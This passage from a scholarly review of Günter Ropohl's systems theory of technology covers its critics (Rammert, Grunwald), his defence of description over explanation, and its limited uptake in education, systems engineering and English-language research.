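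Rammert's other objection is that Ropohl concentrates on machines replacing people in a fixed division of functions, and neglects delegation and self-organised coordination. Rammert overstates his case, since Ropohl also allows for functions that only machines can perform, and his concept of equifunctionality explains why a pilot and an autopilot can take turns. But Ropohl doesn't explain how they settle which of them flies at a given moment, and a mistake about that can be fatal. Agents that can keep or give up goals also make it harder for Ropohl to reserve goal-setting for people.

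### Translation or theory

A more general complaint is that systems theorists only translate what specialists already know into a new vocabulary. Ropohl answers that this alone would deserve recognition, because people who solve practical problems have to cope with a confusing mix of expert languages. His answer is sound, but a common language is useful only to the extent that both engineers and sociologists learn it.

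He also defends description against philosophers of science who rank it below explanation. People want to know what is the case as well as why, and biology and chemistry rely on descriptive systems such as the periodic table. Description also has to come first, since researchers can only explain connections they have already put into words. Karl Popper wanted scientists to test competing hypotheses but left the invention of hypotheses to psychology. Ropohl finds this inconsistent, because scientists need a supply of hypotheses before they can test them against each other. He would map the possible hypotheses before anyone spends money on testing the first one that comes to mind. Such a map also shows which questions nobody asks, perhaps because people in power would not welcome the answers.

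Ropohl's example is the computer models of world development that once caused a great stir. They failed as forecasts, but their builders had listed the important variables and connected them in dozens of equations. He regards each equation as a hypothesis that specialists still had to test. He says the specialists who complained about poor data were exposing their own neglect.

Ropohl is right about rank, since researchers must describe something before they can explain it. But the periodic table is a demanding comparison, because chemists used its gaps to predict unknown elements and their properties. Ropohl's scheme would have rightly directed the Durham researchers to the relations between the task groups, but it wouldn't have led them to expect that separate pay would encourage fourteen groups to make work for each other. Because the scheme has room for every hypothesis, it doesn't help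 researchers choose between them, and Ropohl accepts that testing is a second step.

Ropohl had a related dispute with Armin Grunwald of the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe. Grunwald (1999) reviewed the second edition of the book, and the two later argued over Grunwald's theory of technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's consequences to inform decisions about it. Ropohl objected that Grunwald's theory was incomplete without a theory of how technology arises and how people use it. Grunwald (2008) replied in *Theorie der TA als Theorie der Technisierung?*, and Ropohl returned to the point in 2009. Ropohl is right that nobody can foresee the effects of a device without some idea of how people will use it. But assessors also have to weigh those effects and decide who should have a say, and a theory of how technology arises doesn't settle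 either matter.

### Who took it up

Ropohl was a respected figure in the German philosophy of technology. Colleagues honoured him in 2004 with a collection of essays, *Technikphilosophie im Aufbruch*, which Grunwald also reviewed. The influence of Ropohl's model is harder to establish.

Ropohl wanted to revive the science of general technology. The Leibniz-Sozietät, a learned society in Berlin with a working group on the subject, published volumes on it in 2002 and 2008. Near the start of the 2008 volume, Dieter B. Herrmann writes that modern research examines the natural, social and human dimensions of engineering. Ropohl divides the subject in the same way, but Herrmann's phrase is so general that it is only weak evidence of Ropohl's influence.

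Schools might also have adopted Ropohl's theory. In *Technikbilder und Technikkonzepte im Wandel*, Banse, Meier and Wolffgramm (2002) collect papers from a meeting in October 2000 at which philosophers, historians, engineers and education specialists looked for a shared picture of technology to guide school curricula. Horst Wolffgramm contributed a model in which tools grow more complex as people transfer functions of their work to them. This is close to Ropohl's socio-technical division of labour, but general technology had more than one author, so interest in the field doesn't prove that teachers used Ropohl's version. The cover text of the third edition lists teachers of work and technology among the book's intended readers, but this is evidence only of Ropohl's aims.

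Ropohl's work has been taken up most clearly in systems engineering. ase-wiki's *Systeme der Systemtechnik*, an online glossary hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, mentions Ropohl and defines three kinds of system. The object system is the product and things such as test rigs and laboratory samples. The action system consists of the people and machines that produce it, and the goal system is the ordered set of requirements they work towards.

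These concepts are narrower than those in the book. In ase-wiki, an action system exists to create object systems, so the term covers development teams and their equipment but not the customer who drives the finished car. The goals also form a separate system, while in the book a goal-setting subsystem inside the agent produces them. The only source listed is Ropohl's 1975 introduction to systems engineering, published four years before the book. The glossary thus uses his vocabulary without the wider theory of society that he later built on it.

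English-speaking readers have had to rely largely on Ropohl's short papers, such as a conference paper of 1982 and the article of 1999. The language barrier probably only partly explains his limited reception among them. The term "socio-technical system" already had a well-known meaning in English, which came from research in coal mines and was tied to a method for redesigning work that managers and unions could try out.
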